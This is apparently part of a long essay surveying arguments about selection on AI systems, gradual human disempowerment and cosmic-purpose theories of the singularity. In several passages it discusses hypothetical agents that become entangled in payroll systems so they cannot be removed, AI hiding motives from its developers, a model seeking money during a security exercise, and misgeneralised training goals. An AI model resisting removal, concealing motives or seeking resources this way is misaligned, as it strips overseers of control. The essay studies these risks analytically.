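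Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but object that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders often chose gentle, obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that only holds for blind selection. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and release, those systems are domesticated. Their traits depend on what the breeders want, which can still be dangerous, since an army could breed for lethality. If the companies in the example tested for entanglement and removed half of the agents that had it, the trait would become rarer with every round.

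But a breeder can only remove a trait that somebody has noticed, and Anthropic's pre-release checks missed how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides selfish motives from its breeders must already have those motives, so the hiding can't explain where they came from. This is a good reply about motives, but an agent that a payroll depends on is hard to remove whether or not it has selfish motives.

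Biologists have raised another difficulty for the comparison with dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains how the first might turn into the second. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which had no effect on the farmers' control, whereas AI companies breed for cognitive ability, which may erode the companies' control. Boudry replied to the biologists in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that AI is further from escaping control than they suggest. The two sides largely agree about the theory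 but disagree about how long people will control AI's reproduction.

### Dorrell's machine without a purpose

Hendrycks worries about the traits that selection will give AI systems. Philip Dorrell's 2006 blog post, *The Singularity: Purpose and Transition*, raises the concern that without selection they would lack a purpose of their own. Dorrell defined intelligence as purposeful information processing, and held that purpose always comes from some kind of selection. Living things have purposes because natural selection favoured ancestors that behaved in certain ways. Machines have so far got their purposes from the people who choose to build and use them. A machine could acquire its own purpose only if natural selection acted on it directly, which would require it to reproduce by itself. Dorrell thought this so difficult that the singularity would probably happen first, so he asked where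 the resulting superintelligence would get its purpose.

Dorrell answered that it might not keep one for long. People already outwit the feelings that evolved as signs of success, for example by using contraception or taking heroin. He called this "self-corruption". Natural selection limits it in people, because those who go too far leave fewer descendants. Nothing would limit it in a single giant machine that had no offspring and was clever enough to tamper with its own measures of success. He imagined such a machine reaching its peak at eleven in the morning and corrupting itself three minutes later. Alternatively, it might take control of all resources, prevent any rival from appearing, and then do nothing more.

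Hendrycks's account of retention undermines the step about reproduction. Selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, whoever makes them, so it can act on machines that never copy themselves. Dorrell could answer that if people do the selecting, the purpose is still theirs, but selection by people doesn't reliably pass on their purpose. For example, the researchers who trained an agent to fetch a coin got one that ran to the right instead.

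A system can also have a goal without having a selected function. A driver can plan a trip to an airport that didn't exist when her ancestors evolved, and we can predict her route from that plan without tracing it back to natural selection. Dorrell's argument may show that a non-reproducing superintelligence would have no purpose that selection gave it for its own benefit. But whether the machine represents a goal and acts on it matters more for forecasting, and training can produce that without reproduction. Self-corruption remains possible, but it would require the machine to prioritize its measure of success over whatever that measure was supposed to track.

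### Elster's demand for a mechanism

None of these arguments attributes a goal to the process as a whole, yet it is natural to describe the resulting traits as being "for" something. After 19 rounds of upgrades, many agents are entangled in payroll systems because entanglement prevents removal. In the sense of selected function, entanglement is *for* preventing removal, since that is why selection kept it. This requires no designer, nor any awareness on the agents' part.

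The social theorist Jon Elster thought that social scientists indulged in such talk far too often. High unemployment benefits employers by holding down wages, for instance, but it doesn't follow that unemployment exists for that purpose. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that an unintended benefit explains a practice only if the benefit keeps the practice going through a causal feedback loop. Biologists can usually assume such a loop because natural selection provides one, but social scientists have no equally general mechanism, so they have to identify the loop in each case.

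The entangled agents pass Elster's test because companies remove fewer of them, which leaves more to copy. The insurance firms pass too, because the firm without checks wins customers and more claims then go unchecked. Some of Kulveit and colleagues' claims about states fit the test less well. They suggest that public education can be understood as a response to the state's need for capable workers and soldiers. That need explains the schools only if states with bad schools lost wars or revenue, and then either disappeared or copied their rivals. This probably happened to some extent. But states are few and seldom disappear, so deliberate copying by governments may have spread schools more than selection did. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that an AI-powered state might come to optimise for its own persistence and power. They explain which restraints would disappear, but say much less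 about what would push the state in that direction.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Elster that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before anyone knows the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. That may be enough to explain the past, but a forecaster also needs to know the mechanism, because the feedback loops that made states serve people depended on people's work, which AI would replace.

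Describing the loop explains the outcome mechanistically. In the example of the agents, the replacement rates of 30% and 10% are enough to predict the outcome, and adding that entanglement is "for" something doesn't change the prediction. Some of these mechanisms include purposes, such as the firms' desire for profit, but the result isn't anyone's purpose.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes an objection to gradual disempowerment that resembles Elster's. He thinks defenders of the idea describe the feedback that worsens disempowerment and leave out the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects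 Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

There are already signs of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. In the example of the two firms, a boycott or strike that cost a firm more than $10 million for dropping its checks would work as well as a fine.

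Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes and the other ways people put pressure on institutions, and they think AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people's work is still needed, but there is less to resist then. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less probable, but we can't tell from it which process would be faster.

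### Drift and deliberate transfer

People might also give up control on purpose. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. As with self-driving cars, they think it is irrational or even unethical to refuse AI's help once it demonstrably makes better decisions than people. Mills traced similar views to Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

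Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing over government but thinks letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is desirable in many cases. He would also consider slowing or stopping some uses, to limit job losses or to prevent AI from building more powerful AI with too little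 supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

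Amodei's distinction answers the charge that he favours a deliberate transfer. It offers less protection against drift, which happens one task at a time. A minister might ask an AI system what a law means, then which changes to make, and later how to word them. Each request is reasonable, and the minister still signs the bill. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a government, in which politicians formally make the decisions but depend on AI for nearly everything that goes into them. Amodei's proposed limits might prevent this if they came early enough, but somebody would have to notice that the AI's many separate tasks had come to amount to governing.

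A sincere statement from a chief executive is good evidence about transfer, which somebody has to choose, but weaker evidence about drift. The two insurance firms wanted to keep their checks, and they would have dropped them even if both had published essays in favour of human oversight.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects machines to replace people as the driving force in society. Ball (2026) named this expectation in *The Silent Consensus*. He said in a lecture that people share it because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity, though it is "not my preferred outcome".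 Someone who believes this has less reason to resist each small step toward it, and so may come close to consenting to an outcome they didn't choose.

A forecaster watching for a deliberate transfer of control to AI would look for a law, a contract or a vote by a company's board. Unintended drift would be easier to see in measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and whether new laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

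## Thinkers who give the singularity a cosmic purpose

Some thinkers believe that the growth of intelligence as a whole has a goal, which belongs to evolution, history or the universe, and that the singularity is a stage on the way to it. They also make ordinary causal claims, often in the same sentence, and these can be true even if the purpose isn't real. For example, better communications might draw people together whether or not anything in the universe intends them to unite.

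### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard was a palaeontologist as well as a Jesuit, and he thought of his theory as a continuation of biology. He set it out most fully in *The Phenomenon of Man*, written around 1940 and published after his death in 1955. He observed that matter on Earth has arranged itself into more and more complex units, from molecules to cells to animals with brains, and that consciousness has grown along with complexity. Before humans, evolution kept branching into separate species. Human groups tend to grow together instead, because they can learn from one another and live on a round planet with limited room. Teilhard called the resulting layer of thought around the Earth the "noosphere", from the Greek word for mind.

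Teilhard de Chardin's *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) describes the noosphere, the layer of human thought around the Earth, as if it were a body. Schools and libraries pass on knowledge as chromosomes pass on traits. Each new machine depends on so many others that together they form one mechanism. People linked by radio and television form a "Brain of brains", and computers, which then handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second, speed up its thinking. Teilhard found even unemployment reassuring, because he expected machines to take over manual work and free people for research, which would become humanity's main occupation.

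These are causal claims, and some have proved accurate. Research has grown enormously, and the internet links people more closely than radio did. But Teilhard regarded computers as aids to human thought. According to Undark's *Book Review* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright points out that Teilhard didn't anticipate AI that surpasses individual human brains. If AI also does the research, people who lose their jobs to machines can't all become researchers.

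Teilhard thought the noosphere's purpose was for human minds to converge on a centre he called the Omega Point, perhaps over several million years. He argued that people become more themselves by uniting in a good team or a marriage, and that at Omega each person would be more distinct than ever. Mind would then detach itself from matter, and the exhausted planet would die. He wasn't sure everyone would take part. In one version the convergence is peaceful, and in another humanity splits and only those who accept Omega reach it.

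A future end can't cause earlier events, but Teilhard held that Omega already exists, outside time and space, and called it the "Prime Mover ahead". One of his reasons was that only love could unite people without crushing them, and nobody can love something that doesn't exist yet. An Omega that already exists doesn't require backward causation, but it gives a forecaster nothing to measure, since people drawn to cooperate by Omega would look just like people who cooperate for their own benefit. Teilhard admitted that there was no tangible evidence for his optimism or for the opposite view, only "rational invitations to an act of faith".

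He nevertheless relied on it to forecast that humanity would not end early, though he listed comets, epidemics, war and sterility as ways it could. He reasoned that thought has appeared only once on Earth, so if humanity died too soon the universe would have failed, which he considered absurd. But the path of a comet doesn't depend on whether humanity is replaceable.

Teilhard had a better argument about motivation. He argued that people who can ask whether progress is worth the effort may stop making it, and he predicted "strikes in the noosphere". The argument resembles Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and it could be true even if Omega doesn't exist, since believing in a good outcome would be enough to keep people working. But it may exaggerate how much hope people need. The AI company employee who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity would prefer a different outcome, but apparently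 keeps working anyway.

Teilhard de Chardin accepted teleology, which he usually called "finality". A year after his essay on the noosphere, in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he limited it in a way that many biologists could accept. He thought Darwinians were probably right that only chance and selection were detectable in evolution before humans, but that purpose became visible once people began to plan and invent. This essay's claim is mostly about agent purpose, whereas in *The Phenomenon of Man* Omega has acted obscurely on living things from the beginning.

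### Spirit that comes to know itself

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman (2008) considers a different cosmic purpose in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* He takes it from G. W. F. Hegel, for whom history is the process by which *Geist*, meaning spirit or mind, finds out what it is. In Hegel's view, spirit contains its whole history from the start, as a seed contains the tree, but it can know itself only by meeting something that seems separate from it. Nature plays this role. Hegel cites the philosopher Friedrich Schelling's description of nature as a "petrified intelligence". When scientists discover rational laws in nature, spirit is working through them and recognises itself in what they find.

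In Hegel's account, people pursue glory or power for their own reasons and unintentionally advance spirit's knowledge of itself. They need not know they are doing so. Many suffer for it, and Hegel described history as a slaughter-bench. He still thought spirit would reach full self-knowledge in human beings, in a free modern community.

Zimmerman asks what happens to this story if machines or enhanced humans surpass us. Nearly all of the universe is still unconscious matter, so on this reading spirit has hardly begun to recognise itself. Human bodies are too frail to carry this work into space, so our successors would have to take over. He notes that humans exterminated other species as they came to dominate the planet, and that our successors might do the same to us.

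Zimmerman himself doesn't predict this. He says only that if a *telos* (Greek for an end or goal) helped to produce humanity, it may also be moving the people who now call for something beyond humanity. He worries that these people could be deluded, and that believers in a cosmic purpose might feel entitled to do whatever it seemed to require.

Hegel's scheme gives the order of the stages but barely explains what makes one produce the next. If an engineer designs a faster chip because she wants a promotion, her ambition explains the chip. To show that she also designed it so that spirit could know itself, a Hegelian would need something like the feedback loop Elster asked for, connecting spirit's self-knowledge to her ambition. Without one, a forecaster can expect intelligence to keep growing but can't predict when or through which machines it will grow, or whether humans will survive. Zimmerman's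 worry about the believers is easier to turn into a forecast because it concerns an ordinary effect of a human belief. People who think history is on their side may take larger risks.

### Kurzweil's law and his six epochs

Kurzweil gives the singularity a date as well as a purpose. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his predictions that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. He bases these predictions on what *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents as a general law of evolution, with Moore's law as one case. According to this law, the products of each stage of evolution help to create the next stage, so progress keeps speeding up.

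Kurzweil concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from his estimate that the rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Counting each decade at its starting rate halves the total. Both calculations need a unit of progress, and there is no agreed unit.

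Kurzweil's mechanism is Good's feedback loop, extended back to the beginning of life. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he writes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. He also writes that the evolutionary process of technology "seeks to improve capabilities", and adds in the next sentence that innovators seek to improve things by multiples. That is an agent purpose, which is much less mysterious than the cosmic purpose the quoted phrase suggests.

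In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information resides:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
5. Merger: in human intelligence combined with its technology.
6. The universe "wakes up": in matter and energy everywhere.

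The first four epochs have happened, and a causal account can easily cover them. DNA built brains, and brains built technology. For the fifth, Kurzweil also assumes that humans will combine their brain power with their computer power and so take part in the intelligence explosion. But a law about technology can't show that humans will keep up with it, and so far AI has improved much faster than any means of connecting it to a brain. His date of 2029 looks far more reasonable today than it did in 2005, but even if it proves right, it would support only his forecast for machines.

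In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter to compute as efficiently as possible. How quickly this happens depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. Kurzweil calls the end result "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe", as quoted in Dorobantu's *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (2021). He also gives it a religious meaning. In a passage quoted by Zimmerman, he writes that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, qualities that people have attributed to God in unlimited form. He believes evolution never becomes infinite but heads in that direction.

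If his causal claims are right, intelligence may well fill the universe, but that wouldn't make it the universe's destiny, just as bacteria filling a dish of nutrients isn't the dish's destiny. His claim about love has even less support, because he extrapolates mostly from trends in computing, and making a chip faster doesn't make it more loving.

### Lovelock's electronic life

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, published *Novacene* in 2019. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Biologists criticized the hypothesis as teleological because it seemed to require organisms to look after the planet on purpose. Lovelock disputed this, and in 1983 he and Andrew Watson responded with a computer model called Daisyworld.

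In this model, a planet with dark and white daisies orbits a sun that slowly brightens. Dark daisies absorb sunlight, which warms them, so they do best while the sun is weak. As they spread, they warm the planet. When the sun gets stronger, the white daisies take over because they reflect its light and stay cooler. This feedback keeps the planet's temperature close to what daisies need over a wide range of sunlight, without any daisy or other agent aiming at that result.

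*Novacene* adds a story about energy and information, which Dorobantu summarises in three stages. Plants began to capture sunlight. Steam engines then turned the sunlight stored in coal into useful work. In the coming age, electronic beings will turn sunlight into information. Lovelock calls these beings cyborgs, though they contain no living tissue, and expects them to design and improve themselves by deliberate selection.

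Lovelock expects cyborgs to think about 10,000 times as fast as we do, a difference he compares to the one between people and plants. An hour's conversation with a human would feel to a cyborg like more than a year. He still doesn't expect a war, because the sun is getting hotter, cyborgs will need a cool planet as much as we do, and living things help to keep it cool. He thinks they will therefore keep us, much as we keep pets, and humanity can enjoy a "peaceful retirement" as it gradually fades away.

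This forecast depends on what the cyborgs want. The reasoning is a kind of instrumental convergence, in which almost any goal gives them a reason to keep the Earth cool. This supports keeping forests and plankton more than it supports keeping people, because people have recently done more than any other species to warm the planet. Dorobantu also doubts that a superintelligence would give much priority to overheating hundreds of millions of years away.

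Lovelock believed that information is fundamental to the universe, that the universe favours the emergence of beings who can understand it, and that cyborgs will eventually convert all matter into information. These beliefs come close to giving the universe a purpose, although he had built his Daisyworld model to show that regulation needs none. The fate he predicts for people would be just as likely if the universe did not favour such beings.

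### Wright's test

Wright, a journalist who has written about evolution for decades, is much more careful about purpose than Kurzweil. His book *The God Test* (Simon & Schuster, June 2026) presents AI as a threshold in the history of the planet as well as of technology. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* (2026), he described the stages that led to it. Cells joined to form larger organisms, some of which formed societies. Humans then began a second, cultural kind of evolution, which has extended organisation to the whole planet. Wright borrows Teilhard's noosphere for this last stage and adds that some of the neurons in the global brain are now AI systems.

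Two causal claims support this picture, the first of which concerns training. Engineers once assumed that they would have to tell a machine what words mean. Instead, they trained neural networks to predict what came next in huge quantities of text, which the networks processed only as a series of symbols. The networks developed their own way of representing meaning. Networks trained on images likewise developed detectors for edges, which brains also have. Natural selection took millions of years to produce such abilities, so Wright thinks that training resembles evolution at least as much as it resembles learning, and that people have built "machines that create machines that think".

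The comparison between training and natural selection is loose. Undark calls Wright's use of "mutations" for the adjustments during training particularly confusing. Natural selection works on random variants and keeps the ones that reproduce, while training calculates which small changes to one network would reduce its errors. Both can produce an edge detector, but it doesn't follow that they produce similar goals.

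Wright also argues that customers don't want a perfectly honest AI, according to show notes published by his newsletter, NonZero. Someone who uses an agent to negotiate the price of a house wouldn't want it to tell the seller the most they would pay. Even if AI systems never became deceptive by themselves, people would pay for some deception. In the debate over whether AI companies resemble dog breeders, Boudry and Friederich argued that domesticated AI would have the traits its breeders want. Wright gives a reason to think that the breeders want some of the wrong traits.

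Competition between companies and between countries then makes it hard for anyone to slow down. Wright thinks some form of global coordination will probably come anyway, either by agreement or through a coup or a totalitarian seizure of power. Reaching it by agreement would require what he calls cognitive empathy, the ability to understand how a situation looks to someone else, including a rival. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, that treating AI as an existential race with China is a "suicidal ideology". A country losing such a race might bomb the leading country's data centres.

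The title refers to the bargain gods offer in scripture, that people can be saved if they behave better. Wright writes that we face this kind of challenge "whether or not we live in a universe imbued with purpose", and he doesn't say that a god has arranged the test. He sees a direction in evolution, which he distinguishes from a purpose. Whether the direction is evidence of a purpose is a separate argument, though he is openly sympathetic to the idea that there is one. In the introduction to his earlier book, *Nonzero*, he argued that the trends Teilhard noticed can have a physical explanation and still have spiritual content.

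Wright's forecast would therefore be the same without the cosmic purpose. He predicts that people will flourish if governments cooperate and risk catastrophe if they don't. This forecast depends only on the purposes of customers, companies and governments. Its weakest point is that there is no strong reason to expect governments to cooperate. Scialabba (2026) agrees with Wright that the case for international governance is obvious, but points out that the case for nuclear disarmament was obvious sixty years ago. Wright told Lichtenberg that he took some hope from renewed talks between the United States and China on AI safety.

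### Capital and thermodynamics

The British philosopher Nick Land gives capital the role that Hegel gave spirit. In *Machinic Desire* (1993) he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from whatever it finds. The process he describes runs forwards in time, although the phrase, taken literally, implies backward causation. Firms use machines to make profits and spend the profits on better machines, which bring in more profit. People started the process to get things they wanted, and over time their wants have become a means of keeping it going.

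Land is comfortable with the language of teleology. In *Teleoplexy* (2014), he invented the title word to describe a purpose that emerges from this feedback without anyone having planned it. In a blog post, *Against Orthogonality* (2013), he rejects the idea that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. He argues that final goals in nature have only ever come from means that grew into ends, so a machine that needs intelligence for everything it does would end up pursuing intelligence for its own sake.

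That is a causal claim about minds, and it could be true of some of them. People sometimes start out wanting money for a house and end up wanting money for its own sake. But the evidence from current AI doesn't support the claim. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for money during a security exercise, it wanted the money only to finish the task. In *Meltdown* (1994), Land predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

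Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an optimistic movement that started online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. The founders' *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* (2022) proposes following the "will of the universe", by which it means a tendency in thermodynamics. The movement takes the idea of this tendency from the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that matter with a steady external supply of energy will, under some conditions, arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Larger and more intelligent civilisations use more energy, so the founders conclude that the universe favours them and that people should help them grow as fast as possible.

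England's claim is about how certain collections of atoms behave, not about what the universe wants, and a forest fire also dissipates energy very quickly. Zimmerman mentions the biologist Stanley Salthe, who drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same branch of physics. For Salthe, the universe is trying to return to equilibrium, a state in which nothing more can happen, and evolution is its "devious route to its own negation". People have drawn both purposes from the same law of physics, so the law probably doesn't imply either one.

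The movement is less clear about what happens to people. Its founders write in their notes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, a position that would allow machines to replace us. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent supporter, adopts Land's picture of technology and capital as a single machine but insists that it works for human beings.

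### Last's cosmic evolution

Cadell Last, a philosopher who studied the idea of a global brain, stays closer to Hegel. His *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* (2018) describes a universe that develops from particles to a global civilisation through sudden transitions. The singularity would be the next transition, and Last thinks changes in human ideas would cause it, as people imagine a greater unity than the one they live in and try to bring it about through science and technology.

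Whether they succeed depends on what many people do together, so nothing in the universe guarantees the result. This puts Last's account closer to agent purpose than to a spirit that intended the end from the start. It also makes the account hard to use for forecasting, because people have many incompatible ideas of unity and Last gives no way to tell which will prevail or how soon.

### The predicted fate of human beings

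Most of these writers see roughly the same long trend towards greater complexity and intelligence, and most think it has some larger meaning, but they disagree about nearly everything that might happen to people. A forecaster who believed that the universe aims at more intelligence would therefore still not know which of the outcomes in this table to expect.

| Position | What becomes of human beings | View of cosmic purpose |
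|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | Unite at Omega as distinct persons, though perhaps not all of them | Accepts it |
| Hegelian reading | Hand over to successors, who may exterminate them | Zimmerman raises it as a possibility |
| Kurzweil | Merge with machines | Accepts it as "destiny" |
| Lovelock | Live like pets and gradually fade away | Denies it for Gaia, comes close to it for the universe |
| Wright | Flourish if they cooperate, risk catastrophe if not | Sees a direction, leaves purpose open |
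| Land | Disappear | Says that purpose emerges from capital |
| Effective accelerationism | Prosper, or give way to machines | Speaks of the "will of the universe" |
| Last | Take part in a more unified civilisation | Puts purpose in human ideas |

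## Whether a direction in evolution shows a purpose

Teilhard asked for an act of faith, and Kurzweil hardly argues for the cosmic destiny he describes. Wright has spent more than 25 years trying to make a better argument, starting from biology that a convinced Darwinian could accept. He separates the claim that evolution has a direction from the claim that this direction is evidence of a purpose, so we can test each separately.

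### Wright's argument

Wright thinks evolution works entirely by natural selection, with no force steering the mutations. He suggests that natural selection might still serve a purpose. A clock runs entirely on its gears, yet it has a purpose because somebody made it to tell the time. In a reply reprinted in Why Evolution Is True's *Response to Robert Wright* (2009), he wrote that if there is a God behind natural selection, God drives evolution only in the sense that Henry Ford drives every Ford.

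Wright proposes a test for recognising a purpose without meeting the maker. In his essays for Metanexus, he imagines an alien who lands in a greenhouse and sees that the plants are getting taller. This proves little, since water also keeps moving in one direction. The alien then moves the sun, and the leaves turn to follow it. When the alien cuts off the end of a branch, a new twig sprouts. By adjusting to these changes, the plants show persistence, which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed as a rough sign of purpose. Wright thinks this criterion is too easy to meet, because a river also flows around a new hill. He therefore also requires that the thing adjust by processing information, as a plant does when it responds to light.

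A second alien, for whom a billion years is like a week, watches the whole of life on Earth. If she wipes out everything that flies, flight evolves again. If she kills off the most intelligent animals, others eventually replace them. Wright counts natural selection as information processing because genes spread or disappear depending on how well they suit their surroundings. His argument then has four premises:

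1. Given enough time, natural selection was very likely to produce a species intelligent enough to have culture.
2. Culture was then very likely to produce larger and more complex societies, until they covered the planet.
3. Both processes kept their direction under changing conditions, and adjusted by processing information.
4. The other things we know of that behave like this, such as plants, animals and some robots, have purposes that a designer or natural selection gave them.

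He concludes that there is some evidence, though no proof, that the history of life has a purpose too. This purpose need not come from a god. One possibility he mentions builds on a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin, in which universes reproduce through black holes. If intelligent beings can learn to make black holes, universes that produce such beings will have more offspring. Intelligence would then have the selected function of helping universes reproduce, much as a heart has the selected function of pumping blood.

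Wright (2016), in *Evolution and Higher Purpose*, compares life on Earth to a squirrel developing from an egg. The egg divides into cells that specialise as muscle, lung and brain. The first cell's descendants likewise became plants that make oxygen, animals that breathe it, and people whose computer networks look a little like a planetary brain. If the squirrel's egg is the way it is because of what it grows into, perhaps the same is true of the first living matter.

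### Laws biased towards mind

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a bolder proposal in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He is an atheist, but he doesn't believe that physics, chemistry and chance are enough to explain how the universe came to contain beings who are conscious, can reason and can recognise what is valuable. He thinks a good explanation would show that such beings were at least fairly likely to appear. He therefore suggests that some laws of nature are teleological, though nobody has to intend their results. Where ordinary physics leaves several next steps open, these laws would make the steps that lead towards life and mind more probable than physics alone implies, because they lead there.

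Purpose as Wright describes it doesn't change any ordinary cause, but purpose as Nagel describes it would change how often things happen. If physics alone gave a chemical step a one in 1,000 chance and Nagel's bias raised it to one in 100, the step would happen about 10,000 times in a million trials instead of about 1,000. But Nagel doesn't identify a step or say how large the bias is, so nobody can run the trials.

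In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested something loosely similar. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus. If the virus had caused the resistance, each culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none and a handful had a great many, because a resistant mutant had appeared early in those cultures and multiplied before the virus arrived. So the bacteria's future need for these mutations did not cause them. This is evidence against a bias towards useful mutations, but a rare or weak bias towards minds could have escaped notice.

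It is also unclear why the emergence of mind had to be likely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, and we don't look for a law that favoured it. Nagel would answer that minds are not just one arrangement among many. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how important minds are, and important things can happen by chance.

### Complexity without a drive

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised a well-known objection to Premise 1. In *Full House* (1996), he argued that complexity can increase without anything favouring it. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunk man staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Even if the man is equally likely to lurch either way, he ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him on the other side.

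A small model shows the effect. Sixteen lineages start at the lowest possible complexity. In each round, half of the lineages at every level move up one step. The other half move down one step, or stay where they are if they are at the bottom.

| Complexity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 rounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After 4 rounds | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

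The average has risen from 0 to about 1.2 and the maximum from 0 to 4, although a lineage above the minimum is no more likely to go up than down. The largest group is still at the minimum, as bacteria are today.

Biologists can test whether there is also a drive by looking at lineages well away from the wall. If complexity only spreads, these should get simpler about as often as they get more complex. McShea found no general trend towards complexity when he compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors. In 2008, Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues did find one in the limbs of crustaceans, which became more specialised in many separate lineages. So there seems to be a drive in some groups and for some features, but not a general one.

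This weakens premise 3 more than premise 1. In the model, the maximum complexity keeps rising, and with enough lineages and time it may reach intelligence. But while a plant that has lost the light turns back towards it, nothing in the model returns a lineage to its former complexity. In nature, selection often removes complexity, as when cave fish lose their eyes or tapeworms lose their guts. As Wright says, natural selection adjusts organisms by something like information processing, but it adjusts them to their surroundings, and it makes them simpler where simplicity is an advantage.

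### Would intelligence evolve again?

Gould's second argument was about luck. The Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed from the Cambrian period, contains about 25 basic body plans, of which he thought only four led to modern groups of animals. He saw no sign that the survivors were better adapted. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again if we replayed the tape of life from that point.

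The philosopher McMullin, in *Cosmic Purpose and the Contingency of Human Evolution*, points out an ambiguity in this. Our species may have evolved by chance even if it was not unlikely that some intelligent species would evolve. The evidence for this reply is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued from many such cases that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

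The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne objects in Why Evolution Is True's *Robert Wright in the NYT* (2016) that humanlike intelligence evolved only once. Feathers and elephants' trunks also evolved only once, and nobody thinks evolution was aiming at those. Crows, dolphins and octopuses weaken the comparison a little, since they evolved considerable intelligence separately, but none of them developed technology. A single occurrence in nearly four billion years could be a fluke, or it could be a probable outcome that took a long time. We can't learn much about which it was from the fact that it happened on Earth, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it happened.

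Premise 2 has better support. People in the Americas also developed farming, cities and empires, despite having almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. Wright argues that new technology creates more ways for strangers to gain from cooperating. Greek city-states that had enslaved each other's citizens began to treat each other better once they needed allies against Persia. Wright's explanation treats what people wanted as the cause, and it works whether or not history as a whole has a goal.

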